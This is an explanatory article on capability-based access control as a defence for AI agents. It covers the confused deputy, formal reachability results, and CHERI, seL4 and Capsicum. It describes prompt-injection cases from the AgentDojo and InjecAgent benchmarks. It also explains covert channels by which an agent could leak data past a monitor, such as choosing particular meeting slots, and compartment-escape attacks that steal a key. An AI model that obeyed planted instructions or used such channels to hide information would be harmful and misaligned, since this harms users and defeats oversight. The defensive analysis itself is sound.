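# Unforgeable capability-based access control for AI agents

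## What a capability is and how an AI agent calls tools

Capability-based access control limits what a program can do to files, devices, accounts and other resources. A capability is an access right that names one resource and permits specific operations on it. It is unforgeable, meaning that a program can obtain a capability only by receiving it or deriving it from one it already holds. Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn described the idea in 1966, and engineers have since built operating systems and programming languages on it.

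Capabilities have a new use in AI agents. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as sending an email or making a payment, and other software carries them out. The model can misunderstand its instructions, and a stranger can deceive it through text it reads. If the agent's rights come only from hardware or software that the model cannot influence, even a deceived model might be unable to exceed those rights. How well this works is an open question, because capability systems were developed for typed operations in program code, while people instruct agents in ordinary language.

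Writers on AI usually use "capabilities" to mean the things a model can do, such as writing software or passing an exam. It is clearest to call these abilities and keep "capability" for the access right. The two vary independently, so even a poor model may hold the capability to empty a bank account. Habitat Chronicles' *What Are Capabilities?* (2017), an introduction for programmers, opens with a similar warning, because engineers also use "capabilities" to mean a system's functions.

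### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

The standard illustration of the problem is in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) by Norm Hardy, an engineer at Key Logic, the company behind a capability-based operating system called KeyKOS. The paper tells what Hardy called a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX. Customers who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also wrote statistics about its own use to (SYSX)STAT, so the operators gave it permission to write to files in SYSX. The billing records were in the same directory, in (SYSX)BILL. A customer learned that name and entered it as the destination for the debugging output. When the compiler passed the name to the operating system, the system opened the file because the compiler had permission to write to SYSX, and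 the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found problems with each. The compiler could reject any file outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could reject files in SYSX, but some customers might have legitimate access there, and the name SYSX did not exist when the programmers wrote the code. It could reject only (SYSX)BILL, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its own authority and its caller's, but some applications needed more than two authorities, and rights over things other than files had separate mechanisms. The last time Hardy wrote down the rule for opening a file, it contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

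Hardy's diagnosis separates designation (saying which resource one means) from permission to use that resource. At Tymshare the customer supplied the designation, as a string of characters, and the compiler's licence supplied the permission. The licence was ambient authority, meaning power that a program has because of the account or licence it runs under and can use merely by naming a resource. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) gives the Unix call that opens a file as an everyday example. The program names a file and presents no credential, and the call succeeds or fails. A program is called a confused deputy, after Hardy's title, when someone without authority tricks it into using its own.

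With capabilities, the operators would have given the compiler one capability for the statistics file, and the customer would have passed it another for the debugging file instead of a file name. A customer with no right to write to the billing file has no capability for it, so cannot pass one. Unix programmers can build something close to this today. In UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy*, a small launcher program with limited rights opens the debugging file and passes the compiler a file descriptor. The descriptor is a number that refers to the open file in an operating system table. The compiler cannot gain access to new files by guessing other numbers.

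### Two programs and two files

Mainstream operating systems control access with lists instead. Suppose a machine has two programs, an editor and a backup program, and two files, one of notes and one of payroll data.

| | Notes | Payroll |
|---|---|---|
| Editor | read, write | nothing |
| Backup | read | read |

An access control list is one column of this table, stored with the file. The payroll file's list has one entry, which lets the backup program read the file. A capability system stores each row with its program. The editor holds one capability, for reading and writing the notes, and the backup program holds two, each for reading one file. At any moment both arrangements contain the same information, so many people have taken them to be equivalent.

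Access lists and capabilities give different results when one program makes a request of the other. Suppose the backup program copies files, on request, to a folder that the editor can read. Under access lists, the editor sends the string "payroll". The operating system checks the backup program's entry on the payroll list, and the editor gets a copy of a file it could not open itself. Under capabilities, the editor has to send a capability for the file it wants copied, and it has one only for the notes. Miller and colleagues call this property "no designation without authority" and argue that no access list system can have it, because such systems need a separate set of names for their files.

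In practice, access lists are also coarser than the table suggests. They mostly record user accounts, so an editor and a backup program started by the same person both get all of that person's permissions. Habitat Chronicles points out that a word processor able to save your document can also encrypt all your other files and demand a ransom.

A careless programmer can still reintroduce the confusion. If the backup program accepts the string "payroll" and searches its own capabilities for a match, the editor still gets its copy. Miller and colleagues compare this to a person trying every key on a ring to open a door. A deputy is safe only if it uses each capability solely for the purpose for which it received it.

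*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) models access lists and capabilities in a small formal language and proves that access lists permit every run that capabilities permit, and some others. It also proves that capabilities do not stop every confused deputy attack. They stop many attacks in which the attacker explicitly designates the resource, but an attacker can also designate it implicitly, by influencing which of its own resources the deputy picks. This is somewhat unusual in a compiler but ordinary in a language model, whose choices depend on everything it reads.

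### How a program gets a capability, and how it loses one

Miller, in *Robust Composition*, his doctoral thesis of 2006, set out the rules for what he calls object capabilities. Here every program and every file counts as an object, and a capability is a reference to an object. Objects affect one another only by sending messages along references they hold. The backup program can then come to hold a capability for the payroll file in four ways:

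- Initial conditions: it held the capability when the system started.
- Parenthood: it created the payroll file, and at that moment it alone holds a capability for it.
- Endowment: some other program already held the capability, created the backup program, and built the capability into it from the start.
- Introduction: some other program holds capabilities for both the payroll file and the backup program, and chooses to send the first along the second.

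Introduction is a form of delegation, in which one program passes some of its rights to another. The introducer must already hold both capabilities. Miller sums up the four rules as "only connectivity begets connectivity", meaning that two groups of objects with no reference between them can never acquire one, whatever code they run.

A holder can pass on a weaker right than the one it has, which is called attenuation, but it cannot derive a stronger right from a weaker one. For example, a program with full access to a file can create an intermediate object that answers only read requests, then hand over a reference to that object. Revocation, which means making a right already handed out stop working, also uses an intermediate object. Miller describes a pattern that David Redell published in 1974, in which the giver creates a forwarder and a switch, passes on the forwarder and keeps the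 switch. Turning the switch off cuts access for the recipient and for everyone to whom the recipient passed the forwarder. Critics had long held that capability systems could not revoke anything. Miller and colleagues concede only that the recipient keeps its reference, which no longer gives access to anything.

A reference monitor enforces these rules. It is a trusted component that checks every access and that the program being checked can neither bypass nor alter. The trusted computing base includes the monitor and everything else that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold, including whatever stores the rights and whoever configures them. A monitor enforces only the rule it has, so it can work correctly and still allow an access that should have been refused, as Tymshare's operating system did when it opened the billing file.

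Enforcement must also make the rights unforgeable. Any program can forge a file name, because it can write any string. A C++ program can also forge a memory address by converting an arbitrary integer into a pointer. Four other mechanisms protect better against forgery.

| What protects the right | Why a program cannot make one up |
|---|---|
| Hardware tag | The processor marks memory that holds a capability, and an ordinary write removes the mark. |
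| Kernel table | The core of the operating system stores the rights in its own memory, and the program has only an index into them. |
| Type-safe language | The language has no operation that turns a number into a reference. |
| Cryptographic signature | The issuer signs a description of the right, and any change to the description invalidates the signature. |

A signed right is a string of bits, so its holder can copy it anywhere data can go, as Miller and colleagues note of one early scheme for signed certificates. Unless the issuer ties the right to a particular holder, a program that leaks the string gives the right to whoever receives it.

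### How an agent acts, and how a stranger can steer it

A language model only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by giving it written descriptions of tools, such as functions that read a file or send a payment, and wrapping it in software that acts on what it writes. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes a sample task in which a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a certain file. The model reads the request and the tool descriptions and writes a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and gives values for its arguments. This first call names the tool that reads files and gives the name of the bill. Software outside the model runs the tool and adds the contents of the bill to the text the model reads. The model then writes a second call, for a payment, with the recipient and amount taken from the bill. The loop ends when the model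 writes an answer for the user instead of another call.

The payment goes through because the surrounding software has the user's credentials. *AgentCap* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) observes that these credentials often remain valid for a whole session, whatever the agent is doing. The arrangement closely resembles Tymshare's, because the model supplies the recipient as a string while the permission to pay comes from the session.

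An attacker can exploit this through indirect prompt injection, planting instructions in content that the agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a shared document. (In direct prompt injection, the user types the hostile text.) *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) describes a user who asks a health application for good reviews of a dentist. One of the reviews, written by the attacker, is an instruction to book an appointment. If the agent writes the call that makes the booking, the attack succeeds without any access check failing, because the user's account is allowed to book appointments.

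The agent has become a confused deputy, but one that is harder to fix than Hardy's compiler. The compiler had a separate input for the debugging file, so its programmers could have required a capability there. A model receives both the user's request and the attacker's review as text, and Debenedetti and colleagues point out that it has no formal way to tell instructions from data.

Withholding rights solves the problem in the dentist example. An agent whose task is to find reviews doesn't need a capability for making appointments, and without that capability, any call it makes to book one has no effect. The bill example is harder because the agent needs the right to send money, and the account number comes from a document that someone other than the user wrote. An attacker who changes that number can redirect the payment using only the rights the task requires.

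Capability systems for agents generally place a reference monitor between the tool call and the tool. In one such system, AgentCap, Suresh and Gao leave the model out of the trusted computing base, the set of parts that have to be trustworthy. It includes the component that decides on each request, the wrapper through which the agent calls its tools, the gateway that makes the final check, the cryptographic keys and the underlying transport. They also treat the written policy, and the labels that mark some data sources as trusted, as critical to security. They acknowledge that their review tools cannot compensate for a policy that permits too much.

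### AgentDojo and InjecAgent

Much of the experimental work on these attacks uses two benchmarks. AgentDojo, from ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs, simulates an office workspace with email and calendar, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each setting has working tools and stored data that change as the agent acts. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote 97 ordinary user tasks and a smaller set of attacker's goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account, then paired every task with every goal in the same setting. The first version had 629 pairs. The version Suresh and Gao ran in 2026 has the same 97 user tasks and 949 attacked instances.

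Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes, and researchers measure it both with and without an attack. The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the agent carries out the attacker's action. In AgentDojo, ordinary program code checks whether the task and the attack succeeded by inspecting the state of the simulated bank or mailbox after the run. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a second language model as judge because an injection good enough to fool the agent might fool the judge too. Both figures are needed because an agent that never calls a tool has an attack success rate of zero but is useless.

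InjecAgent, a simpler benchmark by Zhan and colleagues, combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to produce 1,054 attacked instances. Thirty of the instructions aim at direct harm, such as unlocking a front door, and 32 at stealing data. Each test begins after the agent has called the right tool and received a reply containing the planted instruction. A direct attack succeeds if the model's next step is the harmful call, and a theft succeeds only if the model retrieves the data and sends it to the attacker. The calls do not run against any bank or mailbox, so the result depends on what the model writes. The benchmark came with no attack-free runs for measuring utility, so Suresh and Gao had to build 51 of their own.

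Attack success rates from different papers are hard to compare because the papers count successes differently. *Render Before Reading* (2026) tests each pair of task and goal with seven differently worded attacks and counts the pair as a success if any one of them works. A supplementary measure also counts attempts, including calls to the attacker's chosen tool with wrong or missing arguments, so it can include runs where the model tried to follow the attacker but nothing harmful happened.

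The age of the attacks matters more. AgentDojo's stock attack is a message that claims to come from the user and asks the model to do the attacker's task first. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), this attack never succeeded against two current models with no defence on 20 pairs from the banking setting, so a defence had almost nothing to improve. That does not make the models safe. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested ten AgentDojo tasks with one of three texts planted in a record that someone else had written, such as a friend's payment or a calendar event. The stock attack worked on none of the models. An instruction worded as coming from another person in the user's world worked on all of them, and more often than either of the other texts. Ten tasks are few, and the agents ran under the study's own system prompt, but the result is enough reason to distrust a zero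 obtained with the stock attack alone.

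## What theory proves about the reach of a program that holds capabilities

A proof about capabilities applies to every message a program could send, so it can cover even attacks that nobody thought to try when testing the agent.

Under Miller's rules, a program affects other things only by sending messages along capabilities it holds, and it gains new capabilities only in the four ways he listed. Its code only selects among the possible messages, so an analyst can ignore the code and find the limit of the program's reach by assuming that it sends all of them. The program can't reach anything beyond that limit, whether it is careless, brilliant or controlled by an attacker. This applies to a language model as well as to a compiler, because the argument doesn't depend on how the program chooses its messages.

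Miller and Shapiro write in *Paradigm Regained* that such an analysis gives either a reliable "no" or a "maybe". The answer is only "maybe" when a route is open, because the program might never use it or might need help that another program does not provide.

### An agent, an inbox, an address book and a mail sender

The calculation uses a directed graph, with an arrow from each program to everything for which it holds a capability. Suppose an assistant agent can read an inbox and an address book. A second agent, a scheduler, holds a capability for a mail sender, which delivers any text to any address. The program that started the two agents has since dropped its own capabilities for them. The graph has three arrows:

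- assistant → inbox
- assistant → address book
- scheduler → mail sender

We can find everything the assistant can ever reach by assuming that every program passes on every capability it can, drawing the new arrows, and repeating until no more appear. Here the process stops almost at once. The inbox and the address book hold no capabilities to pass on, and the scheduler, which has the mail sender, has no way to send the assistant a message. The assistant could start helper programs, but it could give them only the capabilities it has. It can therefore reach only the inbox and the address book, so no email, however persuasive, can get it to send mail.

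Now suppose the operator had also given the scheduler a capability for the assistant, so that it could send reminders. The scheduler would then hold capabilities for both the assistant and the mail sender, which is all it needs to introduce one to the other. It could also send the assistant a capability for itself.

| Setup | Arrows at the start | Everything the assistant can ever reach |
|---|---|---|
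| No arrow between the agents | 3 | inbox, address book |
| Scheduler can message the assistant | 4 | inbox, address book, scheduler, mail sender |

The fourth arrow changes the answer for the mail sender from "no" to "maybe" before the scheduler has introduced anything. The answer becomes "yes" when the scheduler passes on the capability. Strangers can already influence the assistant through the inbox. Once the assistant also has the mail sender, it can influence the outside world, so a stranger's email could cause it to send the stranger the whole address book.

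An operator who wants the reminders without this risk can connect the agents through a small relay program that forwards text and discards capabilities. Adding the relay doesn't change the result of the simple calculation, which assumes that every program passes on whatever it can. To reach the answer "no" again, the analyst has to read the relay's code and rely on it. Miller and Shapiro call the result a partially behavioural bound, because it holds however the two agents behave but depends on how the relay behaves.

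### Whether a computer can check a policy

In this example, one fixed set of rules governs how rights move. Real systems often have their own rules, such as one that lets a file's owner share it. In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman asked whether a single algorithm could check all such systems.

Their model has a table of rights, like the one for the editor and the backup program, and a finite list of commands that change it. A command first tests whether certain rights are present in certain cells. If they are, it carries out a fixed sequence of steps, with no loops or branches. Each step enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a program or an object. In one example, a command checks that a process owns a file and then enters the right to read that file in a friend's row. A situation is safe if an unreliable program cannot pass a right to someone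 who did not already have it.

Harrison and his co-authors proved that no algorithm can decide safety for every system of this kind. *The Harrison-Rizzo-Ullman result* (Rothstein, 2005) outlines the proof, which makes a protection system emulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The table grows as the machine's memory would, and a particular right leaks only if the machine reaches a particular state. No algorithm can predict for every machine whether it will reach that state, so none can predict every leak.

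The paper does give an algorithm for systems in which each command performs only one step, but it describes such systems as "not terribly realistic". Even creating a file and recording its owner takes two steps.

Despite this result, someone may prove that one particular system is safe, and an algorithm may exist that decides safety for a whole family of systems. Miller and Shapiro complain that readers often take the result to mean that nobody can ever decide safety. Harrison and colleagues had warned against that reading with an analogy from programming languages. No algorithm can tell for every grammar whether it is ambiguous, yet people can write a grammar for a particular language and prove that it is not.

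Take-grant systems are such a family. A program with the "take" right over another can copy any right the other holds. A program with the "grant" right over another can give it any right it holds itself. The only other rules let programs create objects and give up rights. *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (Lipton and Snyder, 1977) showed how to determine whether a program can ever obtain a given right in time proportional to the size of the graph, even though programs may create any number of new objects. Dissatisfaction with informal security arguments motivated the method. *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security* (Jones, Lipton and Snyder, 1976) noted that supposedly secure systems had been broken within hours, and attributed this to simple rules that interact in very complex ways.

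If administrators can add arbitrary conditions for passing on rights, and agents can create further agents, no checker can always determine who could end up with which rights. If the platform instead has a few fixed rules, like those of take-grant, a checker can rerun the analysis whenever someone connects a new tool, but administrators can't add a rule that requires a manager's approval before a right is passed on. Forbidding new agents and new resources during a task leaves the table of rights with a finite number of possible states, which a checker can in principle try one by one.

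### Permission and authority

A table of rights can also mislead someone who reads it correctly, because it lists permissions and not authority. Miller and Shapiro define a program's permission as what it may do directly to objects it can access. Its authority also includes the effects it can cause through other programs. If one program may read a password file and sends copies to another, the second has authority to read the file but not permission.

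The relay between the scheduler and the assistant leaves the same gap. It keeps the mail sender's capability away from the assistant. But if it also carries the assistant's replies, and the scheduler mails out whatever text it receives, the assistant has authority to send mail. An auditor who lists each agent's tools would miss this, because the assistant has no mail tool. Miller and Shapiro make this objection to a 1984 proposal by Karger and Herbert to give security officers a list of everyone with access to a compromised object. The list would omit anyone whose access went through an intermediary, such as the revocable forwarders that careful programmers use.

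The distinction also affects how few rights a program can work with. Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that copy a file. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the program receives two names and has to open the files itself. Since it must work for any names the user might type, it needs access to all the user's files. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's command shell opens both files and hands them to the program. `cat` would work with access to only those two files, although on ordinary systems it still runs with all the user's rights. Like `cp`, an agent's file tool that accepts names as text needs broad rights even for a narrow task, because it has to open whichever files are named.

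### The claim that capabilities cannot confine a program

For about twenty years, papers claimed that a capability system could not stop a program from passing its rights to others. If they were right, capabilities would spread whatever the operator did, and the first row of the assistant's table would be useless. Miller and colleagues trace much of this belief to Boebert's 1984 argument about a system with two clearance levels, in which information may flow up but not down.

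In Boebert's attack, a program at the lower level can read and write a low file, while a program at the upper level can only read it. The lower program stores its own capability for writing to the file in the file itself. The upper program reads that capability and uses it to copy secrets into the file.

The attack works only if programs can put capabilities wherever they can put data. In most capability systems they can't, because the kernel or language runtime distinguishes between the two and controls them separately. An operator can then block the attack by letting the upper program read data, but not capabilities, from the low file. According to Miller and colleagues, a formal verification covers any capability system with such separate controls. Boebert wrote in 2003 that his paper was "no more than an offhand remark".

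Wallach, Balfanz, Dean and Felten made a different version of the claim in 1997. They argued that two programs able to exchange object references can share their capabilities without the system's involvement, so everyone who receives a capability must be trusted to look after it. Miller and colleagues agree that such programs can share capabilities, but reply that programs need a capability to communicate at all, and the operator can withhold it, as in the setup with no arrow between the two agents.

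KeyKOS confined programs in practice with a mechanism called a factory. Karger acknowledged this in 1988, in the same work that called confinement a fundamental problem for capabilities. In Miller and Shapiro's simplified version, a supplier packages its code without any capabilities, and the customer starts the program and supplies all its initial capabilities. Miller and Shapiro compare this to buying a pocket calculator from a manufacturer you don't trust. You can safely type in your finances because you can see that no wire leaves the calculator.

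The critics were right about one class of systems, those in which a capability is only a string of bits, and Miller and colleagues accept that Boebert's result applies to them. An agent platform is such a system if it shows the model its access tokens, because the model can copy a token into an email or a web form. The platform can avoid this by keeping the tokens in the surrounding software and showing the model only labels for them.

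### Leaks of information

In 1973, Butler Lampson posed a stricter form of the confinement problem, in which a customer gives private data to an untrusted service and wants to be sure that the service cannot leak it. Controlling capabilities closes only the overt routes, which are the messages defined by the system's rules. Miller and Shapiro explicitly exclude the other routes from their analysis.

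Those other routes are covert channels, which carry information through side effects that nobody designed for communication. For example, a program with no capability to contact anyone can keep the processor busy for one second to signal a 1 and leave it idle for one second to signal a 0. A second program on the same machine can read the message by timing its own work. A sixteen-digit card number takes about 54 bits, so sending it would take less than a minute. The access graph contains no arrow between the two programs, and the reference monitor can't block the message because sending it involves no request.

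A covert channel lets an agent leak information, but it does not let the agent make a payment or delete a file. The bound from the graph still holds for actions unless the leaked information is itself a right, such as a password or a token that works for anyone who has it.

An agent can also hide information in actions it is allowed to take. If it may book a meeting with an outsider in any of eight free slots, it can send the outsider three bits about whatever it has read by choosing a particular slot. A monitor that checks each booking against the agent's rights would approve any of them. Reducing such leaks requires giving the agent fewer choices that outsiders can see, which usually makes it less useful.

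### Spera on combining safe agents

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, argues that two agents can each be safe alone but unsafe together, so checking each one separately does not guarantee that the pair is safe. Spera uses "capabilities" to mean abilities, such as recognising speech or querying a database.

The central proof involves three abilities, u₁, u₂ and f, where f is forbidden and anyone who has both u₁ and u₂ also gets f. An agent with only u₁ or only u₂ cannot reach f, but two agents that each have one of them can reach it together. The same reasoning applies to access rights. If u₁ is reading the address book, u₂ is sending mail and f is leaking the addresses, the proof applies to the assistant and the scheduler.

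The theorem is correct, but the effect is old, as Spera acknowledges. For decades, security researchers have studied attacks that combine harmless-looking rights. *Detecting Cascade Vulnerability in Linear Time* (2000) deals with a similar problem in computer networks, where each machine has passed accreditation but an attacker can use the links between machines to move data improperly.

The theorem leaves the proofs about capabilities intact, because they cover a graph of all the agents rather than one agent in isolation. In that graph, the assistant's reach grew as soon as an arrow joined it to the scheduler. Spera similarly proposes pooling the abilities of all the agents and computing everything that follows from the combined set. One such computation takes time proportional to the size of the system's description. The theorem also assumes that the agents can pool what they have, which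 two agents with no path between them cannot do. It is still a reason not to approve each agent or tool separately and connect them later. Someone also has to write down which combinations are harmful, since a graph of access rights shows only what an agent can reach.

Spera's data are less persuasive. Of 900 tool-use sequences from two public benchmarks, 42.6% contained at least one step that needed several earlier abilities at once. This suggests that such dependencies are common but doesn't show that they are dangerous. An automated rule identified them in one of the benchmarks, and tests on two further benchmarks are still pending. Spera also has a commercial interest in the method through a provisional patent.

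One of the supporting theorems fails on the paper's own example. Under the theorem, abilities have diminishing returns, so a new ability never adds more to a larger collection than to a smaller one. In the example, u₂ adds one ability to an empty collection but two to a collection that already contains u₁, because having both also gives f. The paper's guarantee for choosing new abilities one at a time, always taking the one that adds most, relies on this theorem, but its central result does not.

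### Gallo on holding a token

Suppose an agent works for two people and holds a token for each, but only the first person may edit a certain file. The second person's request leads the agent to edit the file using the first person's token. A server that checks only whether the token permits editing will accept the edit. Based on cases like this, Gallo (2026) argues in *Proof-of-Continuity* that possession of a token is not enough, and that the server also needs to determine which request caused the action.

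Gallo proves that any check which ignores the history of a request must give the same answer to two requests that differ only in their history. This is close to a tautology, but it leads to a more useful result. No system can have all three of the following:

- checks that ignore history
- agents that hold rights of their own alongside those that come with a request
- protection against confused deputies

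Gallo gives up the first. Each task begins with a set of rights, C₀. Every later step must carry evidence that the previous step caused it, and its rights must be a subset of the previous step's, so that Cₙ ⊆ … ⊆ C₁ ⊆ C₀. A right missing from C₀ cannot appear later in the chain. If a user asks only for a summary of a document, and the document contains an instruction to delete files, the deletion is invalid even if the agent holds a token that would permit it.

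This objection is stronger against tokens than against object capabilities. Gallo concedes that object capabilities already prevent the confused deputy within a single call, because the caller supplies the right with the request. *Beyond Proof of Possession*, a follow-up from September (Gallo, 2026), explicitly allows for capability systems that take history into account. The shrinking sets are a form of attenuation, which capability tokens already offered. Gallo adds the link between each use of a right and the request that caused it.

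That link is hard to establish with a language model. Gallo assumes unforgeable evidence and leaves engineers to work out how to produce it. A misled agent could treat an action as its own idea when somebody's request caused it, and start a new chain with its own rights. The follow-up acknowledges that ruling this out requires a reliable way to attribute effects to causes. But if a model has read a user's request, three emails and a web page before it writes a tool call, the order of events does not show which of them prompted the call.

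The scheme also doesn't help when C₀ already includes the right that the attacker wants to misuse. If an attacker alters the bill in AgentDojo's payment task, the payment is still a valid continuation of the user's request unless C₀ names the payee.

### What every proof assumes

The most important assumption is complete mediation, which means a program can affect other things only through its capabilities. If the assistant can also run shell commands under the user's account, the graph lacks arrows to almost everything the user can access, and the bound computed from it is wrong. A less obvious gap is shared variables, which let two objects interact when neither holds a reference to the other. Miller and Shapiro place Java and Smalltalk outside the object-capability model for this reason.

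The bounds also depend on several other assumptions:

- No program can forge a capability.
- The graph is accurate at the start and includes any capabilities that a supplier built into its program.
- Rights move only by the rules in the model.
- Any relay, filter or revocation switch that the analyst relied on works as intended.
- The real hardware and software match the model. In lecture slides on EROS, a capability-based operating system, Shapiro (2004) described its confinement mechanism as verified and its implementation as unverified. Others have since produced machine-checked proofs for some real kernels and processors.

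For an agent, someone must also translate the user's request into the right set of starting capabilities. The theorems take that set as given. If the user asked for a summary of the inbox and the software also granted access to the mail sender, the proof will correctly show that the agent can send mail.

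## Hardware and operating-system capabilities, by proof and by attack test

The theorems about what a program can access assume that no program can forge a capability or bypass the checks. CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions), a processor design from the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International, builds that protection into the chip. An ordinary processor lets a program use any number as a memory address, within limits the operating system sets for the whole program, whereas CHERI requires every read, write and instruction fetch to have a capability for the memory involved. Arm has built a prototype called Morello, so researchers can attack the design on a real chip.

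Capabilities don't need special hardware. seL4, a small operating system kernel, and Capsicum, an extension to the FreeBSD operating system, enforce them on ordinary processors, but these capabilities control access to units larger than a few bytes of memory.

### How CHERI narrows a right

*An Introduction to CHERI* (Watson, Moore and colleagues, 2019) describes a 128-bit capability for 64-bit machines. Half of it is a memory address. The other half holds permissions, such as reading, writing or running code, and the compressed lower and upper bounds of the memory the capability covers. An additional bit, the validity tag, is stored separately, where programs cannot address it. The processor blocks memory access through any capability whose tag is not set.

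The tag prevents forgery. Special instructions copy a capability together with its tag, but if a program writes ordinary data over any part of a stored capability, the processor clears the tag. If a program, or an attacker sending data over a network, reproduces all 128 bits as ordinary data, the result has no tag and can't be used as a capability.

When the machine starts, the processor clears every tag in memory and gives the firmware capabilities for the whole address space. The firmware derives capabilities for the boot loader, and so on through the operating system to the applications. Each stage can pass on less authority than it received but never more, a rule that Watson and colleagues call monotonicity.

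Suppose a mail program keeps a message in a 4,096-byte buffer and wants an untrusted image decoder to read only the first 256 bytes.

| Step | Memory covered | Tag |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The mail program holds a capability for the buffer | addresses 8,192 to 12,287 | set |
| 2. It derives a narrower capability and passes that to the decoder | addresses 8,192 to 8,447 | set |
| 3. The decoder tries to move the upper bound back to 12,287 | nothing usable | cleared |
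| 4. The decoder tries to read address 9,000 with the result | nothing usable | cleared, so the processor raises an exception |

In the Arm version, the instruction in step 3 completes, but its result is useless. The older MIPS version raises an exception at that step instead. Either way, the decoder can still use its 256-byte capability if it kept a copy, and the mail program still has the full one. The decoder stays confined only if it can't find a copy of the wider capability elsewhere in memory.

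Programs also need a way to call code that has more rights than they do. CHERI allows this between compartments, which are parts of one program that each have their own capabilities. A compartment can hold a sealed capability, which it can pass around but not use or change. A special jump instruction takes a matching pair of sealed capabilities, one for code and one for data. It unseals them and starts the code at a fixed entry point, so the caller can run the code without gaining its rights.

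The whole-program guarantee allows for such calls. Whatever code a compartment runs, the set of capabilities it can reach cannot grow until control passes to another compartment or to the operating system. After that, the set depends on what the other compartment or the operating system returns, just as what the assistant could reach depended on the relay in the earlier example.

CHERI also protects against one kind of confused deputy. An operating system kernel has access to all memory, so a program could ask it to write more data into a buffer than the buffer can hold, and the kernel would overwrite whatever came next. Under CHERI, the program passes a capability for the buffer. If the kernel uses only that capability for the write, the processor stops it at the end of the buffer. Watson and colleagues note that the kernel has to be careful to use only that capability, because it still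 holds others that would let it write past the end.

### seL4 and Capsicum

seL4 protects capabilities with a kernel table. To send a message or map some memory, a program gives the kernel the number of a capability in its own table. The kernel also records which capabilities came from which, so it can revoke one by deleting everything derived from it. On common processors, the smallest piece of memory that seL4 can share is a 4,096-byte page, so it could not give the image decoder just 256 bytes of the buffer.

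*Capsicum* (Watson, Anderson, Laurie and Kennaway, 2010) builds on Unix file descriptors, which already work somewhat like capabilities. A program first opens the files and connections it needs and can restrict each descriptor to particular operations, such as reading. It then enters "capability mode", which it cannot leave. In this mode, the kernel refuses requests that name a file by its global path, but the program can still open files inside a folder if it has a descriptor for that folder. An agent's tool runner could open the folder for one task and enter capability mode before running code that the model wrote.

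### What the proofs cover

Watson and colleagues defined CHERI's MIPS version in a formal language and proved its main security properties with Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof. One of these properties is that arbitrary code cannot increase its own memory permissions before control passes elsewhere. Bauereiss and colleagues extended this work to Arm's design in *Verified Security for the Morello Capability-Enhanced Prototype Arm Architecture* (2022), using a translation of Arm's official specification, which is about 62,000 lines long.

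These proofs apply to the definition of the instructions, so a fault in the chip's circuits could still break the guarantee. To catch such faults, the CHERI engineers rely on testing the hardware against simulators generated from the same definition. Like the theorems about access graphs, the proofs also take the starting capabilities as given.

In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that the seL4 kernel's C code meets its specification. Later proofs about the kernel added an integrity theorem (2011), under which a program can change only what its capabilities allow. They also added an information-flow theorem (2013), which shows that if an operator divides the system into partitions and sets a fixed schedule for them, data can pass between partitions only where the policy allows it.

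Both results assume correct hardware and an initial set of capabilities that matches the policy. The information-flow theorem also doesn't rule out covert timing channels. The theorems cover only the kernel, so if the operator runs a mail server on seL4 and gives it access to every user's mailbox, a bug in the server can still mix up two users' mail.

Capsicum relies on the FreeBSD kernel, which is much larger than seL4 and has no comparable proof.

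### Four ways out of a compartment

Guzairov, Potanin and colleagues (2026), in *A Security Analysis of CheriBSD and Morello Linux*, tested how well compartments isolate code on Morello boards. They assumed that an attacker controls one library inside a larger program, as might happen if someone tampered with an open-source package. The library has its own compartment and may call common system functions. The attacker tries to use it to read or change the main program's data. They excluded attacks that start another program through a direct request to the operating system or that read memory through the system's special files.

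Their main tool is a recursive search. The library starts with any capability it has and searches the memory that capability covers for other capabilities. It then searches the memory those cover, and continues until it finds nothing new. An analyst would do almost the same calculation on the access graph, but the attacker does it on the running program, where the search also finds capabilities that the programmers had forgotten.

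| Attack | Where the library finds a capability | Morello Linux | CheriBSD with its extra protections on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack walking | Left on the stack by earlier function calls | worked | failed |
| Loader leak | In a record returned by the function that loads libraries | worked | worked |
| Heap scavenging | In freed memory that nobody erased | worked | worked |
| Heap storing | Kept by the library itself after it freed the memory | worked | failed |

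CheriBSD, a version of FreeBSD for CHERI, stopped stack walking by giving each library its own stack. It stopped heap storing by cancelling old capabilities for freed memory. Morello Linux had neither protection. In one Morello Linux sample program, the main code sealed a secret so that the library could not read it, but the capability for unsealing it was still on the stack from an earlier call. The library found that capability and used it to read the secret.

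The loader leak is the most serious result because it worked on both systems and was easy to carry out. Programs load libraries while running by calling the standard function `dlopen`, which returns a handle that programmers are supposed to treat as an opaque reference. On both systems, the handle is a capability for the loader's internal record, which contains capabilities for large parts of the library's memory. On CheriBSD, the records also form a linked list, so one call is enough to reach every loaded library and the main program.

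Guzairov and colleagues used this to steal an encryption key on CheriBSD. The main program created a private key with OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, and never passed it to the malicious library. The search started from the loader's records and found 75 capabilities through a library that manages threads. One covered a two-megabyte region containing the key, which the attacker recognised by its standard text header. Using a debugger to find the key's approximate location made the attack easier, and a key stored in binary form would have been harder to spot.

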